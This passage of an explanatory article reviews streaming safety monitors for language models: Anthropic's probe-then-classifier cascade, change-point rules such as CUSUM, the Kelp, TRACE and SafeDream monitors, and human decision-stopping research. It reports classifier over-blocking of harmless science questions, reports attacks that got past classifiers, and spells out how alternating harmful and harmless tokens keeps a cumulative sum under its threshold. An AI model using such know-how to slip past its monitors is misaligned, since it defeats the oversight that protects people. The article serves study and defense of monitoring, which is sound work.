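$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}.$$

Windows much shorter or longer than this worked less well. In use, they replaced the window with an exponential moving average, which requires the system to store only one number between tokens. They do not publish its settings, but the standard form is

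$$m_t = \lambda m_{t-1} + (1-\lambda) z_t = m_{t-1} - (1-\lambda)m_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)z_t,$$

with *λ* between 0 and 1. The second version shows that this is a leaky accumulator. At each token the total loses a fixed share of itself, the middle term, before the new evidence comes in. The decision variable in Resulaj and colleagues' model has no such term, so it keeps everything until the decision.

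Setting *λ* to 0.88 makes the average age of the scores about the same as in the 16-token window. A score's weight halves every five or six tokens, so a score from 50 tokens ago counts for about 0.2% as much as a new one.

Suppose that harmless tokens score −4, harmful tokens score +4, and the alarm goes off when the average reaches +2. A single stray score of +20 in a harmless answer raises the average only to about −1.1. If the answer turns harmful, the alarm goes off 11 tokens later, whether the harmless opening was 100 tokens long or 2,000. A running total that kept every old score at full weight would stand at −8,000 after 2,000 harmless tokens, and would need another 2,000 harmful ones just to return to zero.

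Because the average gradually forgets earlier scores, it can miss evidence that is spread out, a problem that other rules for adding up evidence try to avoid. If an answer contains one mildly suspicious sentence every few hundred tokens, the average returns to its harmless level after each one. The loss is smaller than it would be with moving dots because each hidden state already draws on the whole conversation. A new score can therefore reflect an early warning sign even after the early scores have faded from the average. For the same reason, forgetting old scores can't help if a long harmless opening has diluted the hidden states themselves.

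### Training on answers that share a harmless opening

Each exchange in the training data has a single label, but the probe has to make a prediction at every token. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two answers that begin with the same harmless text. One is labeled 1 because it later turns harmful, and the other is labeled 0 because it stays harmless.

Ordinary training compares the probe's output at every position with the label of the full exchange. Within the shared opening the text is identical, so the probe must give the same probability *p* in both cases. Its combined loss at each of those positions is

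$$-\ln p - \ln(1-p),$$

which is smallest when *p* is one half. Training would therefore push the probe towards a 50% chance of harm on text that contains no harm at all.

A monitor that can cut off an answer has to detect whether the text is harmful yet, so it must be able to give a low score now and a high one later without being penalized for the low one. A score of 50% would be correct only as a forecast, since half of the answers with this opening become harmful.

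The researchers achieved this by weighting each position's loss according to its score:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\,\ell\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}},$$

where *y* is the label, *σ* turns log-odds into a probability, and *ℓ* is the ordinary loss, −ln *p* for a harmful exchange and −ln(1−*p*) for a harmless one. The constant *τ* controls how strongly the weights favour high scores, and the researchers set it to 1.

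Suppose a harmful answer has 100 positions of harmless opening, each scored −4, and 50 positions of harmful text, each scored +4. If every position had equal weight, the opening would add 2.7 to the loss, and training would push its scores up. With the weighting, it adds only about 0.003, so the probe can leave the opening at a 2% chance of harm. The probe can't also score the harmful text low without a large loss. The weights always add up to one, so if all 150 positions scored −4, they would share the weight equally and the loss would be 4.

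The weighting has the opposite effect on false alarms, which it penalizes more heavily. If 10 of 150 positions in a harmless answer score +4 and the rest score −4, the loss is about 0.3 with equal weights and 4.0 with the new weights. The heavier penalty suits a streaming monitor because one alarm ends the answer, however well the probe scored the other positions.

To compare designs, Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 recorded attack conversations from people whose attempts were not in the training data. Averaging and weighting each improved the probe, and using both worked best, outperforming two alternative losses based on the highest score so far. When the probe used all layers, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. This was nearly as few as with a classifier fine-tuned from a complete language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, though the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

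These comparisons use static data, so the attackers had no chance to adapt to the probe. The scoring was also generous, because an attack counted as stopped even if the alarm came after the harmful part of the answer. The figures therefore don't measure how long the probe took to detect an attack.

### A low bound that triggers a closer look

The final system puts the probe in front of a larger classifier. The probe scores every exchange as the model writes, and when its score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. It then combines the two scores:

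$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

If the probe gives a score of +2 (an 88% chance of harm) and the classifier gives −4 (a 2% chance), the combined score is −0.7 (a 33% chance). With a final threshold of 50%, the answer would continue.

In the moving-dots model, a low bound triggers a quick action that is often wrong. The probe's threshold is also a low bound, but crossing it triggers a check by a second stage, so most of the probe's mistakes only use some computing power. During the trial on real traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what reached it.

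An earlier two-stage version screened everything with a language model that used about a third as much compute as the second stage, and passed on about 10%. Its total compute was therefore 0.33 + 0.10, or 43% of what running the second stage on everything would take. With a probe that uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5%, the total drops to about 5.5%, an eightfold reduction, which matches the one that Cunningham and colleagues report.

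The researchers kept the probe's score in the final decision because the probe makes different mistakes from the classifier. On the recorded attacks, the probe and the Haiku-based classifier ranked conversations less similarly than two text classifiers did. Together, the probe and the Haiku-based classifier let fewer attacks through than either did alone. The researchers chose the best weights for the two scores on the same attacks they used for testing, which makes the result look slightly better than it should, but equal weights did almost as well.

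### Results on real traffic and under attack

The trial ran on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. It was a shadow deployment, in which a system records what it would have flagged without acting on it. The table compares the final system with the earlier designs, including Anthropic's rebuilt version of the predecessor.

| System | Computing cost, predecessor = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
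|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small, then larger text classifier | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The figures for computing power and running cost are the most convincing. The final system needs 3.5% of the computing power its predecessor needed, and Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

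Anthropic also describes the 0.05% as an 87% drop from the predecessor's 0.38%. That comparison is less reliable, because the older figure is a share of 5,000 conversations (about 19 of them), while the newer one is a share of individual queries. The rebuilt predecessor refused only 0.073%, and both text-only designs refused less than the final system. The probe's main contribution was therefore to reduce the compute the monitor needs. No one checked how many of the flagged exchanges were harmful, so 0.05% is best read as an upper limit on the share of traffic that would have been stopped by mistake.

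One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, over an estimated 1,736 hours of work, is a good result. No attack got all eight questions answered in the required detail. But if the final system were exactly as vulnerable as the rebuilt predecessor, testers would still find this few vulnerabilities about 15% of the time. The tests of the two systems also differed in their questions, their rewards and the models being guarded. The bounty hunters were not the strongest attackers available, either. Experts outside the programme, using automated tools and a lot of effort, found attacks on the two-stage text version that worked across all the questions.

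These results all concern weapons, so they give little idea of how well the same design would detect self-harm advice or fraud, where whether an answer is harmful may depend much more on who is asking.

### Changes since the trial

Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 Risk Report that it had repeatedly changed its production classifiers to make them cheaper and harder to bypass, so the published weights may no longer be in use.

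In mid-2026, with Claude Fable 5, Anthropic applied classifiers to a second subject, blocking dangerous cybersecurity work, where attackers and defenders often make the same requests. It set the thresholds to block many requests that were probably harmless, an allowance it calls a safety margin. Anthropic made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch and expected the extra false alarms to frustrate users.

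Independent testers soon ran into blocked answers. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, counting these as failures cut the model's score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93.18% to 55.56%. The wide margin and the subject matter each partly explain the drop. The flag rate of 0.05% is an average over traffic in which most people never mention pathogens or reagents, so a working biologist could see a far higher rate. Anthropic later changed the biology classifier so that it triggers on many fewer harmless requests. When it does trigger, a less capable model handles the request.

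Evidence on attacks has become less reassuring. In its June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic reported that thousands of hours of testing had found no method that broadly defeated the new model's safeguards, though it suspected that perfect resistance was not currently possible. In October, Anthropic compared an automated attack system with the best human bounty submissions on eight questions and three generations of its biology classifiers. The automated system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It needed one or two days, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. The announcement gives no scores, so it doesn't show how badly the classifiers failed, but the result means that a low number of successful human attacks is weak evidence of safety against an attacker with good software.

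A monitor can also fail because it isn't running. Cunningham and colleagues had warned that bugs in the surrounding software can defeat a monitor as well as any attack, and Anthropic found a large example in its own systems. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), from May 2025 to April 2026 the blocking classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate the company's models. A setting meant for internal use had disabled both the blocking and the logging. When Anthropic later searched the transcripts, it found no clearly concerning misuse.

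Anthropic has added a check at the end of each response to catch harm that the live monitor misses. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) append a short instruction after the model's reply, telling it to assess the conversation's safety. As with the inserted header, this takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the text. Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of the most serious ones, with false alarms on 1% of harmless conversations. That false alarm rate would be too high for a system that cuts answers off, but this check runs after the answer is complete and gives human reviewers a priority score with each flag.

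## Other rules for adding up evidence of harm

The moving average in Anthropic's monitor discards old scores at a fixed rate, regardless of the new scores. Since the 1940s, statisticians have studied other ways to combine noisy observations as they arrive, and have proved some of them optimal. The proofs depend on what the observer is trying to decide, and deciding whether to stop a harmful answer differs from judging which way dots are moving.

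### Wald's test and the moving dots

Suppose that every observation comes from one of two known distributions, *f*₁ or *f*₂, and the task is to find out which. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test keeps the sum

$$\lambda_n = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \frac{f_1(X_t)}{f_2(X_t)}$$

and stops when it rises to an upper threshold, which selects *f*₁, or falls to a lower one, which selects *f*₂. Each term, called a log-likelihood ratio, is positive if the observation is more likely under *f*₁. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with equally low error rates needs fewer observations on average, as Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) explain in *Beyond boundaries*, a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work. The proof assumes that the observations are independent and that their distribution stays the same throughout.

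Psychologists call the running total that Resulaj and colleagues used for first choices a drift-diffusion model. According to *The Effects of Evidence Bounds on Decision-Making* (Zhang, 2012), the simplest version carries out Wald's test in continuous time. If the dots drift at a rate of *μ* to one side or the other, a total of *x* corresponds to log-odds of 2*μx*, so stopping at a bound *B* means stopping at log-odds of 2*μB*.

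In *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses*, the total starts at the prior log-odds, and each observation adds its log-likelihood ratio. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful, the total should start at −6.9.

Zhang cautions that simply adding up the evidence may no longer be the best strategy when its quality changes during a trial. The change is greater in an answer that starts harmless and turns harmful, because the correct verdict itself changes.

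### When harm starts partway through

Suppose a monitor gives the first ten tokens of an answer these scores, where positive numbers point to harm:

$$-1,\ -1,\ +3,\ -1,\ -1,\ -1,\ +1,\ +1,\ +1,\ +1$$

The harm starts at token 7, and the +3 is a chance spike. Wald's test with thresholds of +2 and −2 reaches −2 at token 2, so it would classify the answer as harmless and stop checking five tokens before the harm begins.

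Looking only at the latest score doesn't work either. A threshold of 2 sets off an alarm on the spike but not on the harmful tokens, which score only +1. Any threshold low enough to catch those tokens also sets off an alarm on the spike.

Statisticians call this kind of problem change-point detection. The observations switch from one distribution to another at an unknown time, and the aim is to raise an alarm soon after the switch but rarely before it. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed the cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM:

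$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t), \qquad S_0 = 0,$$

with an alarm when *S* reaches a threshold *h*. Ideally, each score *z* is the log-likelihood ratio of harmful to harmless text. Harmless tokens lower the sum, but never below zero, so a long harmless opening can't build up credit that later harm has to use up first.

On the ten scores, the cumulative sum goes 0, 0, 3, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. With a threshold of 4, it passes over the spike and raises the alarm at token 10, the fourth harmful token. A moving average that gives each new score a weight of 0.25 does equally well with a threshold of 0.5, peaking at 0.42 on the spike and reaching 0.56 at token 10. (Both thresholds are chosen with hindsight, and neither leaves much margin.)

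The two rules differ more when the evidence is weak but steady. If the harmful tokens scored only +0.3 each, the cumulative sum would still reach 4 after 14 of them, while the average would level off at 0.3 and never trigger. But the cumulative sum would also stop a harmless answer about a sensitive subject after 40 tokens if they averaged +0.1. It avoids such mistakes only if harmless text scores below zero on average, which is hard to arrange for every subject at once.

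Lorden's criterion ranks rules by their worst average delay in detecting a change, over every time the change could come and everything the observer might have seen before it. It compares only rules whose false alarms are at least a given time apart on average. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), a survey, credits George Moustakides with proving that the cumulative sum is exactly optimal by this criterion. Moshe Pollak's milder criterion takes the worst case only over the time of the change, and under it the cumulative sum is optimal in the limit as false alarms become rare.

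*Sequential change detection revisited* (2008) notes that the exact result holds for independent observations with fixed distributions before and after the change. Scores for successive tokens are not independent, because each hidden state depends on the text before it. A learned score also only approximates a log-likelihood ratio. The theorem is therefore a reason to try the rule on language models, but it doesn't guarantee that the rule will beat the alternatives.

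### How short the delay can be

Theory also gives a lower limit on the delay. If false alarms are to come at least *γ* tokens apart on average, then for large *γ* no rule can have a worst-case average delay much shorter than

$$\frac{\ln \gamma}{D},$$

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions after and before the change. A harmful token adds *D* to the sum on average, and the threshold has to be about ln *γ* to keep false alarms that far apart.

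Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, applied this limit to detecting when a model starts to hallucinate, or make things up. The test set had 2,700 answers, 943 of them with at least one hallucination, and the detectors used 33 measurements per token. Itkin estimated *D* at about 3.5. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the shortest possible average delay is therefore about 1.3 tokens.

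Actual detectors were much slower. The fastest, a recurrent network (one that carries a memory from token to token) feeding a cumulative sum, took 11.5 tokens to flag the hallucinations it caught, which were only 24% of the total. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting to the end of the answer, average delays were 56 to 66 tokens.

About two thirds of the detectors' gain in speed over a simple linear classifier came from scoring each token better, and about a quarter came from adding up the scores. The linear classifier, which judged each token separately, took 30.8 tokens to detect harm. A more flexible classifier that also judged tokens separately took 17.9, and adding a cumulative sum to it cut this to 13.4. The further gain from the recurrent network was too small to distinguish from noise.

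One false alarm per 100 tokens is far too many for a system that cuts answers off, since answers in this dataset averaged about 120 tokens. Because of the logarithm, though, a stricter limit costs surprisingly little delay. At one false alarm per million tokens, or about one in 2,000 answers of 500 tokens, the minimum delay rises only from 1.3 to 3.9 tokens. For the best detector, whose score captured 0.78 of the available 3.5 units per token, the same formula gives a rise from 5.9 to 17.7. (The formula is optimistic, as the observed delay at the looser limit was about twice the predicted one.)

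A typical hallucination in this dataset lasted about 11 tokens, so a detector that needs 18 will often still be accumulating evidence when the hallucination ends. Harmful instructions usually run longer, which should make them easier to detect. Itkin's other numbers may not apply to harm either, because the detectors did not use hidden states and no attacker was trying to evade them.

### Scores that resist falling

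Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Kelp*, describe a streaming monitor from Alibaba that learns how quickly to replace old evidence. It keeps a memory *s*, a list of numbers that it updates at each token:

$$s_t = (1-g_t)\,s_{t-1} + g_t\,\hat{s}_t.$$

Here *ŝ* is a proposed new memory based on the current hidden state and the old memory, and *g* is a learned weight between 0 and 1. The update is a moving average with a variable weight, so strong evidence can replace the memory almost at once, while ambiguous evidence barely changes it. A small extra step then moves the memory further in the same direction. At every token, a classifier converts the memory into a probability of harm.

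Li and colleagues had labels only for whole answers. They trained the monitor to rate the first ten tokens of every answer as safe and the last ten according to the answer's label. They also penalised any change in the score between neighbouring tokens, and added a further penalty when the harm score fell.

For a harmful answer, the score best meets these requirements by rising once and staying high. For a harmless one, the score has to be low at both ends, so any rise in the middle is penalized. The training therefore discourages chance spikes more than it teaches the monitor to recover from them. The rule about the first ten tokens also has a drawback, because it trains the monitor to rate an opening as safe even when the answer is harmful from its first word.

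The memory and the training penalties worked much better together than either did alone. On answers to WildGuard requests, a basic probe had an F1 score of 0.50 when a single flagged token was enough to stop an answer. Adding only the memory gave 0.51 and adding only the penalties gave 0.41, but adding both gave 0.83. The memory alone scored 0.84 when only the verdict on the last token counted. Counting every token can't make a monitor miss more harmful answers, so the drop from 0.84 to 0.51 must come from false alarms on earlier tokens. The penalties mattered much less on another set, S-Eval, where the memory alone already scored 0.90.

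Kelp's score can still fall. In Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, it cannot. A recurrent network estimates *q*, the probability that harm begins at a given token if it has not begun already, and the monitor combines these estimates into a cumulative risk:

$$R_t = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{t} (1 - q_i).$$

Each token multiplies the remaining chance of safety by a number no greater than 1. The monitor can stop the answer when *R* crosses a threshold, which the researchers set at 0.5 in their main tests. TRACE also assigns each hidden state to one of 800 learned patterns, which leaves a record that people can inspect afterwards. In tests on one model, giving the detector these patterns as well as the hidden states changed its F1 by at most 0.007.

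To apply this rule to the ten scores, suppose that scores of −1, +1 and +3 correspond to *q* values of 1%, 10% and 30%. The risk jumps to 31% at the spike on token 3, rises to 33% by token 6 and passes 50% at token 9. The alarm comes one token sooner than with the cumulative sum, but only because the spike still counts. If token 3 had scored −1 like its neighbours, the alarm would have come at token 13.

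The formula treats each *q* as final, although later text can show that an earlier alarming word was harmless. A full Bayesian calculation allows for this. If harm has a chance *ρ* of starting at any given token and *z* is a log-likelihood ratio, the odds *O* that it has already started are

$$O_t = e^{z_t}\,\frac{O_{t-1}+\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

Under these assumptions, an alarm based on this probability has the shortest average delay for a given false-alarm rate. With *ρ* at 1%, the probability reaches 23% at the spike, falls back to 2% by token 6 and climbs to 68% at token 10.

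| Rule | Threshold | Token 3 (spike) | Token 6 (last harmless token) | Token 10 | First alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest score | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 | Token 3 |
| Plain sum | 2 | 1 | −2 | 2 | Token 10 |
| Moving average | 0.5 | 0.42 | −0.40 | 0.56 | Token 10 |
| Cumulative sum | 4 | 3 | 0 | 4 | Token 10 |
| Bayesian probability | 50% | 23% | 2% | 68% | Token 10 |
| Cumulative risk | 50% | 31% | 33% | 56% | Token 9 |

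### What happens in long answers

Ten tokens are too few to show the worst weaknesses of these rules. The plain sum does well in the table, but after 100 harmless tokens at −1, it needs 102 harmful tokens at +1 to reach its threshold of 2. After the same 100 harmless tokens, the moving average needs five harmful tokens and the cumulative sum needs four.

The cumulative risk has the opposite problem. If *q* is 1% at every token, the cumulative risk passes 50% after 69 harmless tokens, and a single 30% spike at token 3 makes it pass 50% at token 35. For a harmless answer of 1,000 tokens to stay below 50%, *q* must average less than 0.07%. A network can learn values that low, because training penalises a high final risk on harmless answers, but small errors add up over a long answer.

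When Garg and colleagues sorted the harmless answers in S-Eval by length, most of TRACE's false alarms came in the longest fifth. We would expect this from a risk that can only grow, but the same was true of Kelp, whose score can fall.

Part of the explanation is that a monitor that stops at the first alarm has more chances to make a mistake in a longer answer. The content of the answers probably matters too. Between 50% and 85% of answers to the harmless part of S-Eval were refusals, depending on the model. Refusals tend to be short, so the longest fifth probably contains many of the answers that discuss a sensitive subject in detail. The effect of length was less consistent on WildGuard. A fairer test would compare harmless answers of different lengths on the same subjects.

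### TRACE against Kelp

Garg and colleagues tested both monitors on answers from three open models. They had to rebuild Kelp because its published code did not include trained versions for these tests. Kelp's code and paper also differed on several details, including which layer of the model to read, so they followed the paper where it was explicit and chose the layer themselves. Their version generally had lower F1 scores than the original, as this table shows. The last two columns give the share of harmless answers stopped.

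| Model and test set | Kelp, as first published | Kelp, rebuilt | TRACE | False alarms, rebuilt Kelp | False alarms, TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, WildGuard | 0.833 | 0.803 | 0.837 | 7.5% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, S-Eval | 0.925 | 0.896 | 0.935 | 10.9% | 7.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, WildGuard | 0.812 | 0.693 | 0.789 | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, S-Eval | 0.959 | 0.919 | 0.961 | 12.2% | 2.7% |
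| InternLM3-8B, WildGuard | 0.770 | 0.735 | 0.734 | 6.7% | 8.1% |
| InternLM3-8B, S-Eval | 0.903 | 0.904 | 0.918 | 7.8% | 4.2% |

TRACE beats the rebuilt version of Kelp in five of the six comparisons, sometimes by a wide margin. Against Kelp's published scores, it leads in four by 0.015 or less and trails in the other two by about 0.02 and 0.04. Differences of this size may not mean much, since TRACE's own score for Llama on WildGuard had a standard deviation of 0.029 over three training runs. The two monitors are probably about equally accurate, and the comparison doesn't show whether preventing a risk score from falling makes a monitor better.

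Their timing also varied from test to test. At the thresholds used in the table, TRACE caught 87.0% of InternLM's harmful WildGuard answers and Kelp caught 82.4%. But among the answers each one caught, Kelp's median alarm was earlier, at 10.8% of the way through compared with 17.0% for TRACE. When the researchers set both thresholds to allow about 5% false alarms on separate data, TRACE caught more harmful answers in all six tests and had the earlier median alarm in four.

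These positions don't measure detection delays, because nobody had labelled where the harm started. An alarm 10% of the way through an answer is late if the first sentence was harmful, but if the harm came at the end, it is a false alarm that happened to be useful.

### A zone of doubt

Some attackers spread a harmful request over several turns of a conversation, none of which looks alarming on its own. Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, apply the cumulative sum to turns instead of tokens. Before each reply, their system estimates from the model's hidden state how likely the model is to comply with something harmful, and converts this estimate to log-odds, Λ. The sum is

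$$G_t = \max(0,\; G_{t-1} + \Lambda_t - \kappa),$$

where *κ* is the average log-odds in harmless conversations. Subtracting it keeps the sum near zero in an ordinary conversation.

The system raises an alarm if *G* reaches a threshold. If *G* is somewhat below the threshold, a small network simulates how the model's state would change over the next three turns. It runs eight simulations with user messages drawn from past attacks and eight with harmless messages. The system raises the alarm early if the attack messages increase *G* much more than the harmless ones do.

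With a threshold of 4 and a zone of doubt above 2, the ten scores would trigger this closer look twice, at token 3 and at token 9. If the closer look is reliable, it would raise no alarm on the spike and would catch the harm one token earlier than the cumulative sum alone.

In 30,000 attack conversations averaging about five turns, SafeDream raised its alarm an average of 1.11 turns before the model first complied. It also raised false alarms in 7.9% of harmless conversations. Without the cumulative sum, the alarm came 1.49 turns before compliance, but the false alarm rate rose to 13.8%. The sum therefore delayed the alarm but reduced false alarms, as a higher bound makes a person judging dots slower but more accurate.

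Removing the simulations cut the lead to 0.53 turns and raised false alarms to 10.2%. The simulations can only add alarms to those from the sum, so removing them should not have raised false alarms, and the two versions must also have differed in their thresholds or trained scores. The results come from one model, Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4o wrote the harmless conversations and a separate automated system produced the attacks, so differences in style may have made the attacks easier to detect.

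### Whether later text can clear earlier suspicion

Once an alarm stops an answer, there is no more text to read, so the text after an alarming passage can clear a suspicion only while that suspicion is below the threshold. Each rule makes a different assumption about how later text should do this.

If a monitor uses only the latest score, one harmless token erases all earlier suspicion. A moving average discounts older evidence at a steady rate. In the cumulative sum, harmless text cancels earlier suspicion point for point, but the total can't fall below zero. A plain sum has no such floor, so harmless text can also offset later harm. The Bayesian calculation lets the odds of harm fall, but always leaves some chance that harm will start at the next token. TRACE never lets suspicion fall, and Kelp's training pushes its score toward the same behavior. SafeDream's sum can fall between turns,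 unless the simulations set off an alarm first.

Li and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that once part of an answer is unsafe, later tokens should not make the monitor treat it as safe again. This is right when the earlier text was actually harmful, because the user has already read it, but it is less convincing when the monitor only suspected harm and may have been wrong. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a monitor that blocks an answer at the word "overdose" when the answer is about preventing one.

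When a token looks unsafe, one system runs a second check that predicts what the answer is about to say, and blocks the answer only if the prediction also looks unsafe. On four sets of sensitive but harmless requests, adding this check cut over-refusal from an average of 28.7% to 7.2%, while the success rate of attacks rose only from 12.0% to 12.5%. However, the answer continues while the check runs, so the system blocks harmful answers later than it would without the check.

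Attackers can also exploit a rule that lets harmless text offset evidence of harm. If an answer alternates three harmful tokens at +1 each with three harmless ones at −1 each, the cumulative sum rises to 3, falls back to zero and repeats, so it never reaches its threshold of 4, however long the answer is. But with the same values of *q* as before, the cumulative risk passes 50% at token 13.

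## What it costs to refuse late and to refuse early

A monitor that raises its alarm sooner leaves less of a harmful answer on the screen, but it has less evidence and stops more harmless answers. The right balance depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. In people, researchers have varied one of these factors directly by making it harder to change direction during a reach.

### When a correction takes more effort

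In *Motor Effort Alters Changes of Mind in Sensorimotor Decision Making*, Burk, Ingram and colleagues (2014) repeated the moving-dots experiment with four people, who trained for weeks and then completed at least 2,000 trials in each of four conditions. In three conditions, the targets were at angles of 15, 30 or 45 degrees. A wider angle meant that a hand already moving toward one target had to travel further to reach the other. In the fourth condition, the angle was 15 degrees, but the robotic handle resisted movement across the gap between the targets.

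In the easiest condition, people changed their minds on 1% to 5% of trials. Greater effort reduced that rate by up to 90%, and the reduction with wider angles was significant for three of the four people. The resisting handle made no significant difference, perhaps because the force was too weak.

Participants mostly didn't take longer over their first choices when they knew a correction would be harder, and those choices stayed about as accurate as before. Burk and colleagues had deliberately not pressed them to hurry, and expected that people under time pressure would slow down.

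How effort reduced the changes is less clear. The paper's abstract attributes the drop to a higher change-of-mind bound and less time spent processing late evidence. Its results section instead describes a lower bound at the widest angle for three people, combined with a shorter deadline. According to its discussion, the data cannot separate the two explanations. The experiment therefore shows that effort affects what people do with late evidence, but not which setting of the model effort alters.

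A language model can stop about as easily after 1,000 tokens as after ten, but stopping later prevents less harm.

### A race between acting and stopping

Sometimes the aim is to abandon an action without choosing another. Psychologists study this with the stop-signal task. *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions* (Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues, 2019) describes the task in detail. In a typical version, people press a key as soon as an arrow appears. On a quarter of trials, a stop signal follows the arrow after a short delay, and they have to hold back the response they are preparing.

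Gordon Logan and William Cowan explained performance on this task as a race. The arrow starts a "go" process, the signal starts a "stop" process, and whichever finishes first determines what happens. If *G* is the time the key press would take, *d* the delay before the signal and *s* the time that stopping takes, then

$$P(\text{failing to stop}) = P(G < d + s).$$

Researchers can't time a successful stop directly because it produces no response. Instead, they adjust the delay before the stop signal, *d*, until people fail to stop on half of the stop trials. At that point, *d* plus the time needed to stop, *s*, should be close to a typical response time.

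Jana, Hannah and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal cascade of frontal, motor and muscle processes underlying human action-stopping*, ran the task with 42 people in their first two experiments. Stopping took an average of 207 milliseconds, and key presses took an average of 483, with a standard deviation of 94. If response times followed a bell curve, a stop signal 150 milliseconds after the arrow would come too late 9% of the time, and one 350 milliseconds after it would come too late 78% of the time. Real response times are more skewed, but later signals still come too late more often.

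People can stop successfully more often by delaying their response to see whether a stop signal comes. Verbruggen and colleagues advise researchers to keep stop signals rare and tell participants not to wait, because waiting changes what the task measures. Stopping can also fail because the stop process never starts. Jana and colleagues estimated that this happens on about 4% of stop trials.

Even when people stop in time, their muscles have often started to respond. Jana and colleagues recorded a burst of activity in the finger muscles on about half of the successful trials, roughly half as large as the burst before a real key press. The burst began to fade about 147 milliseconds after the stop signal, 60 milliseconds sooner than the standard estimate of stopping time. They suggest that the difference reflects a final ballistic stage, which begins once muscle activity is too far along for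 the movement to be stopped.

*Cortical Contributions to Attentional Orienting and Response Cancellation in Action Stopping* describes a proposal that people truly cancel an action only in the trials with a muscle burst, and that in the others they withhold the action before it begins. Refusing at the first word is like withholding, and refusing partway through an answer is like cancelling.

Other researchers have located the point of no return for movements that people start when they like. According to *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, people could still cancel a movement if the stop signal came more than about 200 milliseconds before it began. *Probing for Intentions* cites a different estimate, 130 milliseconds. Both figures are fairly close to the time it takes to stop, as the race model would predict.

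Whether the point of no return matters depends on the action. A key press either happens or doesn't, but *Global Motor System Suppression as the Primary Mechanism of Human Action Stopping* reports that people could also interrupt a reach that was already under way. A text answer is more like the reach, because it can be stopped partway through.

The race then determines how much text gets out before the response stops. If a model writes 50 tokens a second, a check that takes 25 milliseconds lets through one or two more tokens, and a check that takes half a second lets through 25. An agent's action, such as sending an email, is more like the key press.

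### What a late refusal leaves behind

The most obvious drawback of refusing late is that the user has already read some harmful text. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind Kelp, give some idea of how much that could be in *From Judgment to Interference*. They collected about 29,000 answers and labelled the harmful words in each. In harmful answers to harmful requests, about a third of the words were harmful, spread roughly evenly from beginning to end.

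Those answers averaged about 416 words, or perhaps 550 tokens. If harm grows in proportion to the number of harmful words, the first 50 tokens account for about 9% of it. This estimate is rough because one sentence can contain the crucial step of a recipe while the surrounding paragraphs add little. The labels are also rough, because a language model picked out the harmful sentences and software then marked every noun, verb, adjective and similar word in them as harmful.

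Deleting an answer the user has already read does not make them forget it. In January 2025, journalists noticed the Chinese company DeepSeek's app displaying politically sensitive answers and then deleting them. Li (2025), reporting for the German broadcaster DW in *What questions will China's DeepSeek not answer?*, asked the app in English whether Taiwan is a sovereign state. The app displayed a 662-word analysis, deleted it seconds later and offered to talk about something else. It also deleted a 677-word answer about camps in Xinjiang and an 800-word one about Tibet, each within about two seconds. Radio Free Asia's *How does DeepSeek answer sensitive questions about China?* (2025) also reports answers that appeared and then vanished.

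These deletions were political censorship rather than protection from dangerous instructions, but they show the limits of deleting an answer after displaying it. The DW article quotes the deleted answers and advises readers to save theirs quickly.

A late refusal also wastes the computation spent on the abandoned text. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback*, when a classifier stops one of the company's newer models partway through a response, the customer pays the normal rate for the request and for everything the model had already written. If the classifier stops the model before it writes anything, the customer pays nothing in some categories, including cybersecurity. In others, including biology, Anthropic charges even for an early refusal, to discourage large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It does this only in categories where it measures few false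 alarms.

The interruption can also disrupt the rest of the conversation. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* tells developers to remove or rephrase the turn that triggered the refusal, or to clear the whole history, because otherwise the refusals will continue. It also tells them to discard the partial answer as incomplete, but the user may already have read it.

Developers can instead have a second model take over. If the text was already streaming to the user, the second model continues from the partial answer. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, documents a choice between continuing the partial answer and writing a new one. Continuing means that a user with a harmless request doesn't have to start again. But it also puts the second model in much the same position as a model given the opening of its answer, and earlier experiments found that supplying an opening can make a model more likely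 to comply.

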